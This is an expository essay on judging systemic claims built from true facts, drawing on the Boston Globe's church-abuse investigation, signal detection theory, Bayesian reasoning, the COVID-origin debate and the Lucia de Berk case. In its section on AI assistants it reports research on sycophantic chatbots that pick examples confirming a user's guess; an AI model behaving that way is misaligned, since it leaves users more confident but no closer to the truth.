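# When an AI assistant should connect true facts into a larger systemic claim

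## True facts, false conclusions and missed patterns

A systemic claim is a claim that several separate facts share one underlying explanation, such as a policy, an incentive, a common cause or a secret plan. Investigative reporters, auditors and historians make such claims in their work, and conspiracy theorists make them too. AI assistants make them whenever they read a set of documents and tell a user what the documents show together. The larger claim can be false even if every fact behind it is true, but anyone who refuses to connect facts for that reason will miss real wrongdoing.

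The Boston Globe was right to join the facts in its investigation of the Catholic Archdiocese of Boston, which it began to publish in January 2002, and its reporters left a good record of how they checked. The investigation started with one priest, the Rev. John Geoghan. In June 2001 Cardinal Bernard Law, the head of the archdiocese, acknowledged in a court filing that he had moved Geoghan to a new parish in 1984 despite knowing of accusations that Geoghan had molested seven children. The church maintained that Geoghan was an aberration. In *Priest Scandal*, Pfeiffer (2003) recounts how her four-person investigative unit, the Spotlight Team, set out to test that claim, although the church had no duty to open its records.

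Part of the answer was already in the directory of priests and their assignments that the archdiocese published every year. Some priests were listed with "sick leave", "awaiting assignment", "clergy personnel office" or "unassigned" instead of a parish. Any one of these entries is innocuous, since priests fall ill and wait between postings. But the reporters knew that Geoghan had spent time on sick leave between parishes, and victims told them that officials often gave priests these labels after receiving complaints. So the team went through nearly two decades of directories and entered into a spreadsheet the full assignment history of every priest who had ever been given one of the labels. The number of priests with these labels rose from about two dozen in a typical year in the mid-1980s, out of more than 1,000 priests, to more than 100 by the mid-1990s.

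### How the reporters tested the pattern

Columbia University's *Organizing the Files*, a case study of the investigation, notes that there were legitimate reasons for sick leave and that the directories "by themselves proved nothing". The directories gave the team leads, and the checks came from other sources. Walter Robinson, the team's editor, describes those checks in Nieman Reports' *Shining the Globe's Spotlight on the Catholic Church*. In September 2001, confidential sources gave him the names of more than 30 priests whose cases the church had secretly settled, and most of those names were in the spreadsheet. This was a test because the sources had not drawn their list from the directories. If the labels had been unrelated to abuse, these priests should have appeared in the spreadsheet about as often as any others.

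The team also searched a state court database for lawsuits by victims, then collected the docket numbers of every civil case that the relevant lawyers, including the cardinal's own, had handled since the late 1980s. Some numbers returned no information, and clerks explained that judges had impounded the files. The Globe went to court and got them opened instead of counting the missing files as proof of a cover-up. After the first stories ran, victims telephoned to name the priests who had molested them, and many of those names were already in the original spreadsheet. Pfeiffer says in Boston Magazine's *Baring the Cross* that until then the team had not been sure what it was putting together.

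The rising count partly reflected a belated clean-up. Robinson (2002), in *Scores of priests involved in sex abuse cases*, put the number of sidelined priests at 107 in 1994, and took the figures as strong evidence that Law had moved decisively against abusers after 1992, when a scandal in a nearby diocese brought a flood of complaints. The spreadsheet counted removals, so it supported the claim that many priests were involved but could not establish that their superiors had known and kept quiet. The case for concealment rested on the secret settlements, which lawyers on both sides called hush money, and on the church's own papers and testimony. In a deposition that The Pulitzer Prizes reproduce among the Globe's winning stories, a bishop who had been Law's top deputy agreed under oath that the archdiocese had a policy of avoiding scandal where possible.

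### Why checking each fact cannot settle the larger claim

A fact-checker going through the Boston directories line by line would have passed every entry, since each priest did have the status that the archdiocese had printed. The entries would also have passed if the archdiocese had simply had an ageing clergy in poor health. No single entry shows the rise from roughly 2% of priests to roughly 10%, which is what needed explaining. Both the rise and its explanation are properties of the whole set.

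One mistaken example does not make the claim false either. Two of the sidelined priests insisted to the Globe that the church had removed them over alcohol. If so, their cases did not belong to the pattern, which still held without them.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests whether software can detect a false story made of true claims. It starts with accurate summaries of television episodes and literary works and has a language model rewrite them so that each claim remains correct but the story as a whole is wrong. A checker that splits such a text into single statements and looks each one up should find nothing false.

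This kind of checking leaves out the links between the facts. Some links are reported, meaning that a source states the connection, as when a victim describes a complaint and the sick leave that followed it. Others are inferred, meaning that the reader supplies a connection that no source reports, as when a reporter saw "sick leave" beside the name of a priest he knew nothing else about and thought of abuse. Inferring a link is not improper, and most discoveries probably begin that way, but it is a problem when the writer presents an inferred link as a reported one.

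The Globe's story of 31 January 2002 separated confirmed cases from inference fairly well. The spreadsheet had flagged 102 priests from the early to mid-1990s. Public records, lawyers and some of the priests confirmed that the archdiocese had settled abuse claims against at least 30 of the 102. The story's main figure, at least 70 priests with settled claims, came from lawsuits, lawyers' counts and interviews with victims. For the rest of the 102, the link between label and abuse was an inference, and the Globe wrote only that the data strongly suggested large numbers.

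### Two errors, and the trade between them

Credulous synthesis means accepting a systemic claim that the facts do not support. A newspaper would have committed it by printing all 102 names as abusers based on the directories alone, even if most of the names had later turned out to be right. Reflexive dismissal means rejecting a systemic claim because of its kind or reputation, without weighing the facts. Pfeiffer told Boston Magazine that if someone had come in a year earlier with a story of more than 90 implicated priests and $30 million in settlements, it would have sounded like "one of those wacky tips" and the team would have thrown the person out.

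Both are faults in the way someone judges, and a careless judge is sometimes lucky. To count how often judges are actually right, psychologists use signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on noisy evidence. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains it mainly through memory experiments, in which people say whether they have seen a face before, but points out that a criminal trial has the same structure. So does a verdict on a systemic claim:

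| | Judge accepts the claim | Judge rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Hit | Miss |
| **Claim is false** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Credulous synthesis tends to produce false alarms, and reflexive dismissal tends to produce misses.

The theory assumes that each case leaves the judge with an impression of some strength. True claims make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Coincidences can look like plots (psychologists call the habit of seeing meaningful connections among unrelated things apophenia), and a competent cover-up may look like nothing at all. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells real patterns from false ones, which the theory measures as the distance between the two groups in standard deviations and writes as d′. The criterion is how much evidence the judge demands before saying that a pattern is real. The formula for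 sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Wixted compares a person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms to one with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first gets 1 − (−1) = 2, and the second gets about 2 − 0 = 2. Their sensitivity is equal. The second person just says yes more readily.

Now give 100 true systemic claims and 100 false ones to four imaginary judges. The first two have the rates of Wixted's pair, the third is the lenient judge's mirror image, and the fourth has a higher sensitivity:

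| Judge | d′ | True claims missed | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Balanced | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Strict | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| Balanced, more sensitive | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose a few bad theories fool the balanced judge, who then becomes more suspicious of all such theories. The judge will feel they have learned something, because false acceptances fall from 16 to 2. But misses rise from 16 to 50, so total errors on this set of claims rise from 32 to 52, and the judge is no better at telling one kind of claim from the other. Becoming more suspicious of institutions instead has the opposite effect and moves the judge towards the lenient row. Only the last row has fewer errors of both kinds than the balanced judge.

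The best criterion depends on how many of the circulating claims are true and how much harm each kind of error does. The Globe in effect used two criteria. Its editors ordered a full investigation after a handful of interviews, when a false alarm would have wasted some weeks of work. They required much more evidence before printing that a man had abused children.

### Evidence that both errors are common

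A simple count of right answers hides all this. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* points out that two people can get the same score on a misinformation survey even though one systematically believes everything and the other disbelieves everything. Research on conspiracy belief has had a worse version of this problem, because most of it presented people only with unverified or implausible theories, so someone who rejected every theory without reading it would get a perfect score.

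*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (Robson, Martire and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 247, 663 and 343 participants, in which people said how far they believed 32 claims. Half the claims were conspiracies on the official record and half were unverified theories. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination between the two, the average scores were 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63, only modestly better than chance. People who believed more of the unverified theories also tended to believe more of the real conspiracies, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.70.

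In the second study, the researchers sorted participants into 258 "Indiscriminate Believers", 205 "Indiscriminate Sceptics" and 200 "Good Discriminators". On an 11-point test of scientific reasoning, the believers averaged 5.6, the sceptics 6.2 and the good discriminators 7.7. The difference between believers and sceptics was not statistically significant. In the third study, the sceptics scored higher than the believers on two of three reasoning and knowledge tests, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well participants discriminated.

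The group sizes do not represent shares of the public, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people who endorse fringe theories. A more serious limitation is that participants were not asked to draw conclusions from a set of facts. They reported what they already believed about existing claims, and some of those beliefs are simply historical knowledge. Still, some people evidently reject claims of real conspiracies along with imaginary ones, and their scepticism is poor evidence of good judgment.

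Attempts to teach people better judgment face the same trade-off. *True discernment or blind scepticism* (O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan, 2024) compared four interventions in two studies with 1,766 participants in total. Inoculation, which prepares people in advance to resist misleading arguments, made them less susceptible to new implausible conspiracy theories but did not improve their critical appraisal of plausible ones. Only an intervention that explicitly discouraged blind scepticism improved appraisal of both kinds. The interventions had small to moderate effects. Excess doubt may even be the more common error. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes signal detection work by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, which found that bias more often leads people to doubt true information than to believe false information.

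### Why the question presses on AI assistants

An assistant has to decide whether to connect facts far more often than a reporter does, and usually with less chance to check. A user who asks for a summary of forty documents wants the facts connected, but in fluent prose an inferred link looks the same as a reported one. For example, the sentence "the church placed him on sick leave after the complaint" may come from a victim's testimony, or the model may have combined the date of the leave from one document with the date of the complaint from another. The user would have to go back to the sources to find out, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

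Users also ask leading questions. Someone who asks why a diocese hides its abusers on sick leave has already chosen the facts and linked them, and an assistant that simply answers has accepted the claim without judging it. Models may also tend to see connections even without a leading question. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), most of them rated ambiguous events as more connected than people did.

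A single model talks with many people and applies much the same criterion in every conversation, so its errors accumulate in one direction. Newspaper editors have different criteria, so when one buries a story, another may print it. If a million users each bring the model a systemic claim, and half of the claims are true, a model with the lenient judge's rates endorses 250,000 false ones. If its developer reacts to the embarrassment by making it warier of anything that resembles a conspiracy theory, and its rates become the strict judge's, it dismisses 250,000 true ones.

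## How much a set of true facts supports a larger claim

Becoming a more sensitive judge of systemic claims means giving each fact the weight it deserves, and probability theory has an exact rule for that. Bayes' rule is easiest to use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable the claim is, relative to its rivals, before anyone considers the facts. Odds of 1 to 99 mean one chance in a hundred. The likelihood ratio is how probable a fact is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The posterior odds are what the odds should be after taking the fact into account.

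Suppose five inspectors leave a government regulator in one year. All five had written reports critical of large companies, and a journalist suspects a purge. Purges are rare, so her prior odds are 1 to 99. In an ordinary year each inspector has a 10% chance of leaving, and in a purge each critical inspector would have a 30% chance, so each departure has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the departures are independent, she can multiply the ratios to get 3⁵ = 243. The posterior odds are 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. With only one departure, the probability would have been about 3%.

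She then learns that all five signed non-disclosure agreements when they left. If the regulator makes everyone who leaves sign one, the agreements are as probable without a purge as with one. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, so they don't support the claim of a purge, even though they look like signs of a cover-up. If none of the five had another job to go to, that may be stronger evidence of a purge, because people who resign by choice usually have one. The critical inspectors who stayed are evidence against a purge, but she can only consider them if someone tells her about them.

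### When one cause explains several facts

The multiplication is valid only if the facts are independent under each hypothesis. Whether you assume that there was a purge or that there wasn't, learning that one inspector left must not change the probability that the next one did.

Now suppose that all five worked in a regional office that the regulator closed as part of a reorganisation. The five departures still happened, but they count as one event because the closure caused them all. If management closes such an office in 10% of ordinary years and 30% of purge years, the departures together have a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds of a purge are then 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

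Most real cases fall between these two. The correct procedure is to count the first fact in full, then ask how much more probable each later fact is if the claim is true than if it is false, *given the facts already counted*. The middle row of this table assumes a ratio of 1.5 for each departure after the first. The last column shows the result for a regulator with a history of purges, where the journalist might reasonably start at 10%.

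| How the departures are related | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of a purge, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 243 | 71% | 96% |
| Partly dependent | 15 | 13% | 63% |
| One reorganisation explains all five | 3 | 3% | 25% |

The journalist may not know whether there was a reorganisation. Suppose that in any year, whether or not there is a purge, there is a 1% chance of some event that would make all five leave. Five independent departures in an ordinary year have a probability of only 1 in 100,000, so such an event is about a thousand times more probable as an innocent explanation. Once she allows for it, the joint likelihood ratio drops from 243 to about 1.2. She would therefore learn far more by finding out whether such an event happened than by finding a sixth departure. If she can rule one out, the ratio returns to 243.

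### The price of added detail

Stories like this one tend to gain details. A source tells the journalist that the minister ordered the purge to protect a bank run by a friend. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, so it can never exceed the probability of either. If ministers order one purge in five, and do so to protect a friend in one in four of those cases, the prior probability falls from 1% for a purge to 0.05% for the full story. Yet the full story may feel more believable because it includes a motive.

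Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people misjudge how much a set of facts supports a claim. They described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked how likely various statements about her were. In several versions of the task, between 50% and 90% of participants rated "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than one of its parts, usually "bank teller". Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

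Brotherton and French (2014), in *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested whether people who believe conspiracy theories are more prone to the conjunction fallacy. They gave 91 members of the public in London 24 short scenarios. In one, a drug tester at a pharmaceutical company discovers that a popular medicine raises the risk of heart disease. Participants rated the chances that a computer failure destroyed his data, that he was taken off the project, and that both happened. Anyone who rated both events together as more likely than either one alone had committed the fallacy.

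Almost everyone made at least one conjunction error, which means judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The average was about 8 errors in 24, and the number of errors correlated with belief in conspiracy theories at 0.37. In a second study, with 95 psychology students and a more general measure of conspiracy belief, the correlation was 0.29. Believers also made more errors on neutral scenarios, such as one about a pub with a beer garden, so a special suspicion of drug companies does not explain the result. Brotherton and French think that people who readily see a causal link between two events may find the pair more probable than either alone.

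The relationship is modest, since a correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation. The "believers" in the first study were just the upper half of the sample, and their average score was below the midpoint of the belief scale. They made 9.7 errors, compared with 6.6 in the lower half, so people who doubt conspiracy theories often commit the fallacy too. PsyPost (2021) describes a later study by Albert Wabnegger and colleagues that tied the errors more closely to contexts matching people's worldviews. The study could not establish whether the errors lead to the beliefs or the reverse.

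Adding a detail to a claim makes it less probable at the outset, but the detail can sometimes make up for this by making the facts more probable. Someone who still believes in the purge might say that management disguised it as a reorganisation, which would make the office closure certain instead of merely possible. But by the earlier figures only 30% of purges take that form, so the probability of a disguised purge starts at 0.3%. The closure is ten times as probable under a disguised purge as in an ordinary year, which raises that probability to about 3%. The probability of a purge without that added detail had already reached 3%, so the detail doesn't make the believer's claim any more probable.

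### Why a coherent story can be false

Statements can fit together equally well whether they are strong evidence or no evidence, though people often take the fit as a sign of truth. Suppose three former inspectors each say that the director told them to go easy on banks. If they speak independently and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 27. If each has a grievance and would say this whether or not it was true, each ratio is 1, and so is the combined ratio. If the three agreed on the story beforehand, their statements count as only one witness's.

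The philosopher Erik Olsson argues in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement between reports adds credibility only if the reports are independent and each has some credibility by itself. Even when both conditions hold, no measure of coherence can rank sets of statements so that, other things being equal, the more coherent set is always more likely to be true. Olsson proved this, as did Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

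Bovens and Hartmann's version of the proof depends on how reliable the sources are. With good sources, the main danger is that a single report is mistaken, so the better set is the one in which no statement is likely to be false while the others are true. With poor sources, two or three reports could easily be mistaken at once, which can reverse the ranking. The statements fit together equally well in both situations, so fit alone cannot determine which set to believe. The Boston Globe's list of secret settlements was valuable because it came from people who had not seen the reporters' spreadsheet. A list compiled from the same directories as the spreadsheet would have matched it even better but added no support.

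### The origin of COVID-19

All of these difficulties arise in the dispute over where COVID-19 came from. One of the two main hypotheses is zoonosis, in which the virus passed to people from an animal, perhaps at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. The other is that it leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied coronaviruses.

In February 2020 a group of scientists published a statement in The Lancet condemning what they called conspiracy theories that the Covid-19 virus did not have a natural origin. The next year a joint report by the World Health Organization and China judged a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". Channels TV reported that critics said the investigators had not seriously evaluated the possibility. This was reflexive dismissal, whatever the virus's origin. A leak could happen by accident, without a plot, although somebody would have had to conceal it afterwards.

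There was concealment. Scott Alexander writes in *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that leaked messages show virologists privately putting the odds of a lab leak at about 50-50 while agreeing to obscure this in public. The Chinese government restricted research into the origin and withheld data. But it withheld data about the market as well as the laboratory, and it had reasons to hide an embarrassing outbreak from either. If so, its secrecy has a likelihood ratio not far from 1, which makes it weak evidence for either origin.

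The most thorough attempt to settle the question with Bayes' rule was a debate with $100,000 at stake. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, offered to defend the conclusions of Rootclaim, a project he had founded to apply the rule to contested questions. Peter Miller accepted and argued for zoonosis. Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician, judged about 15 hours of argument. Both decided for Miller in early 2024.

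Both debaters, both judges and two spectators multiplied out their own likelihood ratios. The odds below come from logarithms in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*:

| Who | Final odds, rounded |
|---|---|
| Saar Wilf, arguing for a leak | 500 to 1 for a leak |
| Scott Alexander, spectator | 16 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Daniel Filan, spectator | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |
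| Will van Treuren, judge | 300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Eric Stansifer, judge | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Peter Miller, arguing for zoonosis | 500,000,000,000,000,000,000 to 1 for zoonosis |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, which overstates the real disagreement. During the debate, Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to one in favour of a leak to illustrate what happens if nobody allows for human error, and Miller replied with an absurd figure of his own. Astral Codex Ten later apologised for presenting Miller's number beside Wilf's corrected one. Without Miller's estimate, Wilf and the judges still differ by a factor of more than 100,000, although they heard the same evidence.

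### Where the numbers came apart

Much of the gap comes from the early cases at Wuhan's Huanan market. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor there, as were the next four, and half of the next 40 had links to it. Miller reasoned that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and since about 1 in 10,000 residents worked at the market, the chance of it surfacing there was 1 in 10,000. Wilf objected that this is only half of a likelihood ratio. The other half is the probability that the outbreak would start at the market if the virus came from an animal, which he put below 10% and later below 3%. He also thought a crowded seafood market was a natural place for an early cluster however the virus reached the city, which would make the market cases nearly worthless as evidence of its origin.

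Alexander started with a factor of 10,000 for the market evidence. He divided it by four because a natural outbreak in Wuhan could have begun somewhere other than the market, then by five in case his reasoning was wrong, which left 500. Wilf cited later outbreaks at markets, but investigators had traced most of them to imported frozen food or migrant workers, so Alexander did not accept that the market evidence should count for nothing.

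The two sides also disagreed about whether the market cases were independent evidence. Wilf's side argued that doctors had looked for the disease mainly in people with a market connection. If so, a single decision about whom to test would explain a whole cluster of cases, as the office closure explained five departures. Miller answered that the authorities began looking for market links only on 30 December, too late to have produced the pattern in the earliest cases. Checking a suspected common cause directly, as Miller did, is better than adding more cases that might share it.

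Miller almost completely ignored dependence in his own calculation. He multiplied probabilities for about twenty stages, some of them about the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus that helps it infect cells in the human airway. He gave a 1 in 10 chance that laboratory scientists would choose one unusual feature of the site and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add another, for a combined chance of 1 in 200. But Astral Codex Ten points out that scientists who do one strange thing with the site may well do another, perhaps because they are testing strange designs. If so, the second feature is much less surprising once you know of the first. Small mistakes of this kind compound over twenty stages and make the final number meaningless.

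Wilf was right to be wary of extreme factors. In his example, a DNA match that only one innocent person in a billion should produce by chance is much weaker evidence of guilt than a billion to one, because laboratories mix up samples and people frame each other. If such things happen once in a thousand cases, the match favours guilt by only about 1,000 to 1. He also noted that an analyst should rarely find huge factors on both sides of a question. If one fact favours a leak by 10,000 to 1 and another favours zoonosis by 10,000 to 1, an extraordinary coincidence has happened whichever is true, and a mistake in the analysis is more likely.

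But it is hard to know how far to discount estimates. Alexander imagines someone who lists 100 far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of modesty, is only 99% sure that each one is false. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 37% chance of sunrise. Discounting unevenly also distorts the result. Wilf said that he could have claimed a million to one against the furin site arising naturally but chose a factor of 20 instead, while Miller's figure of 10,000 for the market was not discounted. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf complained that judges who could not settle a point had in effect averaged the two sides, which favours whoever gives the more extreme number. The judges denied that their verdicts rested on the calculations alone, but the complaint is valid for anyone who does combine estimates this way.

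### Where official assessments stand

Official bodies still disagree. In June 2025 an advisory group to the WHO concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests the COVID virus reached humans from bats, either directly or through another animal. The WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses, including a lab leak, must remain under consideration until China shares more information. In *COVID's origins*, a comment in Nature, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that there could be no certainty about when, where and how the virus entered the human population without more data. According to Health Policy Watch, the group ruled out imported frozen food as the source and found deliberate manipulation of the virus largely unsupported.

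The US government takes the opposite view. In January 2025, the CIA said that a research-related origin was more likely, though it had low confidence in that judgment. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says in *Press Releases 2026* (2026) that work at the Wuhan institute is "widely viewed" as the source, which is hard to reconcile with the WHO group's conclusion.

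Some of the newly released material is weaker evidence than it looks. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes an assessment that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities and research activities that a laboratory origin would require. That removes an objection to the leak hypothesis, but it is not much evidence that a leak happened, because an institute that never leaked anything could have had the same capabilities. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) reports an accusation that, if correct, is a reason to trust the earlier intelligence assessments less but hardly bears on where the virus came from.

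### The case for writing the numbers down

These problems can make explicit numbers seem not worth using. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on his reasons and added a calculation only because he had criticised Rootclaim's and thought it fair to attempt his own. Van Treuren thought that such analyses "maximize legibility, not objectivity", and that they hide intuition in the choice of inputs. Alexander's first attempt contained errors and put the probability of zoonosis at 99.999%. He planned to ignore that result and keep his estimate of about 90%.

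The debaters' tables are still very useful, however, because they show where the disagreement comes from. People who never calculate anything disagree just as badly without having to show why. If one person is 99% sure of a leak and another is 99% sure of zoonosis, their odds differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. In the reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Rootclaim points out that if the market evidence were given no weight, Alexander's remaining figures would favour a leak at 94%. So a reader who wants to know which of them is right can start with the market evidence.

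Numbers also make it harder to add excuses without accounting for how unlikely they are. One of Wilf's allies suggested that the scientists had deliberately imitated a natural virus, which would explain why some features do not look engineered. That idea can answer almost any objection when it is only put into words, but in a calculation it has to be multiplied by the chance that the scientists wanted to imitate nature, which leaves it possible but gives it less weight.

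None of this makes the final figure trustworthy. Alexander proposed that Rootclaim test its method by training five people in it, having them analyse the same question independently, and seeing whether they get similar answers.

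## How the facts were selected

Anyone who applies Bayes' rule starts with a list of facts. If those facts reached the reader because someone or something selected them, they are filtered evidence. Most of what people read is filtered, including news stories, search results and a friend's account of a suspicion. The reader has to weigh both the facts and the fact that these particular ones were shown.

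A coin puzzle in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* shows how much the selection can matter. A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so the three heads seem to make the odds 8 to 1 that it does. That is correct only if the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, by Zack M. Davis, considers a speaker who reports every head and no tails. The other seven flips must then have been tails, which makes the odds 16 to 1 against a coin that favours heads.

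Another speaker might want to show three heads and report any three. Ten flips will include at least three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads, but also 70% of the time if it favours tails, so the report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked the three flips before seeing them | 89% |
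| Looked for any three heads to show | 59% |
| Named every head and no tails | 6% |

The speaker says the same true words in every row. A speaker who picks the flips in advance is in effect giving a random sample, so the facts count in full. The other two speakers are advocates, who know more than they say. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and it can be done with a very small share of the facts. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still give about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for a long report that lists only real flips and suggests the coin favours tails.

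People can also filter evidence without hiding anything, by searching only where they expect support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses a chatbot that does this for its user. The user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. If the guess is "numbers that go up by two", the chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, that all three numbers are even. Batista and Griffiths prove that if a chatbot keeps drawing its examples from the user's guess, and users take them for a fair sample, each user grows more confident while users as a group get no closer to the truth. In their experiment, 29.5% of people found the rule from random examples, compared with 5.9% who found it with an ordinary chatbot.

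Ignoring every fact an advocate presents would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for dismissing anything unwelcome. Someone who already knows the best evidence for their own side has no reason to think an opponent is hiding more of it, so the opponent's facts still count. Selected facts are most dangerous to someone hearing about a question for the first time, from one side only.

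### Looking in a hundred places

Suppose the journalist who suspected a purge at the regulator examines 100 features of the five departures, such as the dates, the inspectors' ages and the wording of their letters. In an ordinary year each feature has a 5% chance of looking odd. She should expect five oddities even if nothing is wrong, and if the features are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If she finds five and publishes only those, her readers may multiply five chances of 1 in 20 and get 1 in 3.2 million, when the chance of finding five or more among the 100 was about 56%.

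This mistake is called the Texas sharpshooter error, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the tightest group of holes. Statisticians call the underlying problem multiple comparisons. In an example from *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), 1,000 events fall at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is above 93%.

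One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply each probability by the number of comparisons. With 100 features, the journalist would take an oddity seriously only if its chance of arising in an ordinary year was below 0.05%. But the correction makes it easier to miss a real pattern, and it requires an honest count of everything she looked at, which a reader who sees only the finished article doesn't have.

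Testing the pattern on fresh data is usually better. The journalist can check whether her five oddities appear in another group of departures that she suspects for independent reasons. If the oddities were accidents, each again has only a 5% chance of appearing, so on average about 0.25 of the five would recur. She must choose which oddities to check before she looks, and the new data must not come from someone who already knows what she hopes to find.

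### How Lucia de Berk became a suspect

A Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison in a case that had nearly all of these faults. In 2001 she worked at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague, where colleagues had been gossiping for some months about her difficult childhood and striking personality. When a child in her care died suddenly, the hospital immediately announced that the death was completely unexpected. Officials then looked back for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations. The resulting table listed eight incidents in 343 days, all on de Berk's shifts, although she had worked only 142 of the ward's 1,029 shifts.

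Investigators then turned to the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked earlier. On one ward there, she had worked 58 of 339 shifts and been present at 5 of 14 incidents. On another, according to the records, she had worked only one shift, and one of the ward's five incidents happened during it.

*Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) describes how the children's hospital arrived at its figures. The people who compiled them worked in a great hurry and were already convinced that they were dealing with a serial killer. The head paediatrician had been building dossiers on selected earlier events. Deaths and emergencies that doctors thought they could explain did not count as incidents, and several medical experts called an event inexplicable explicitly because de Berk had been there. When one incident that the hospital had first attributed to her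 turned out to have happened during her vacation, the hospital decided that it was not an incident after all.

Eight out of eight is much weaker evidence when the list is made this way. If her presence makes people more likely to class a death as suspicious, most suspicious deaths will fall on her shifts whether or not she has harmed anyone, so the likelihood ratio could be close to 1.

### One in 342 million

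Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who had graduated in mathematics, analysed the figures for the prosecution. He asked how often a nurse would be present at so many incidents if they fell on shifts at random. For a ward with n shifts and k incidents, the probability that exactly x incidents fall on the r shifts of one nurse is

C(r, x) × C(n − r, k − x) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the children's hospital, the formula gives about 1 in 9 million. Elffers recognised that the hospital had noticed de Berk because of these same incidents, and that it might have noticed any of the ward's 27 nurses in the same way. He therefore multiplied the probability by 27, which raised it to about 1 in 335,000. The other two wards gave about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14, and he multiplied the three results to reach 1 in 342 million.

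Elffers told the court that this did not make de Berk a murderer. He wrote that she might be a bad nurse or have had harder shifts, or that someone might have set her up. But the media reported the number widely, and journalists who had doubted the case were convinced by it. The court sentenced her to life in prison in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

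The appeal judges wrote that statistical calculation played no part in their verdict. They relied on toxicological evidence about one death, and then on a chain argument in which that death made the others easier to prove. But Gill and colleagues argue that the raw count of incidents had already convinced the judges and many of the medical experts. If so, the medical evidence was not independent of the count and could not corroborate it. The judges also found no trace of how the defendant had killed many of the patients, and took this as a sign that she was a particularly refined murderer.

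### What the recalculations found

Multiplying the three results was an elementary error. *On the (ab)use of statistics* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical nurse who has worked on 100 wards. On each ward, she had about an even chance of seeing as many incidents as de Berk did. Multiplying those 100 chances gives an extremely small number, although nothing unusual has happened to her.

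Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, accounts for the number of tests. Applied to Elffers's three results, it gives about 1 in 1.6 million. Gill and colleagues give 1 in a thousand, but Elffers's figures do not seem to produce that result. With either figure, the evidence would still have looked damning, so correcting the arithmetic alone would probably not have saved her.

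The factor of 27 is harder to correct. Meester and colleagues compare it to asking whether a lottery was fair after John Smith of Leiden has won. You could calculate the chance of a winner in his street, city or province, and the draw gives you no basis for choosing among them. Elffers chose the ward, but the hospital or the whole country would have been just as defensible and would have made a coincidence much more probable.

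Using fresh data avoids this choice. The closest to fresh data in this case was the Red Cross Hospital record, since de Berk was already a suspect when investigators turned to it. She had worked three shifts on one ward there, but the table listed only one. With that corrected, Fisher's method gives a probability of about 1 in 50 for the two Red Cross wards together, and even those incidents came from a search with a suspect in mind.

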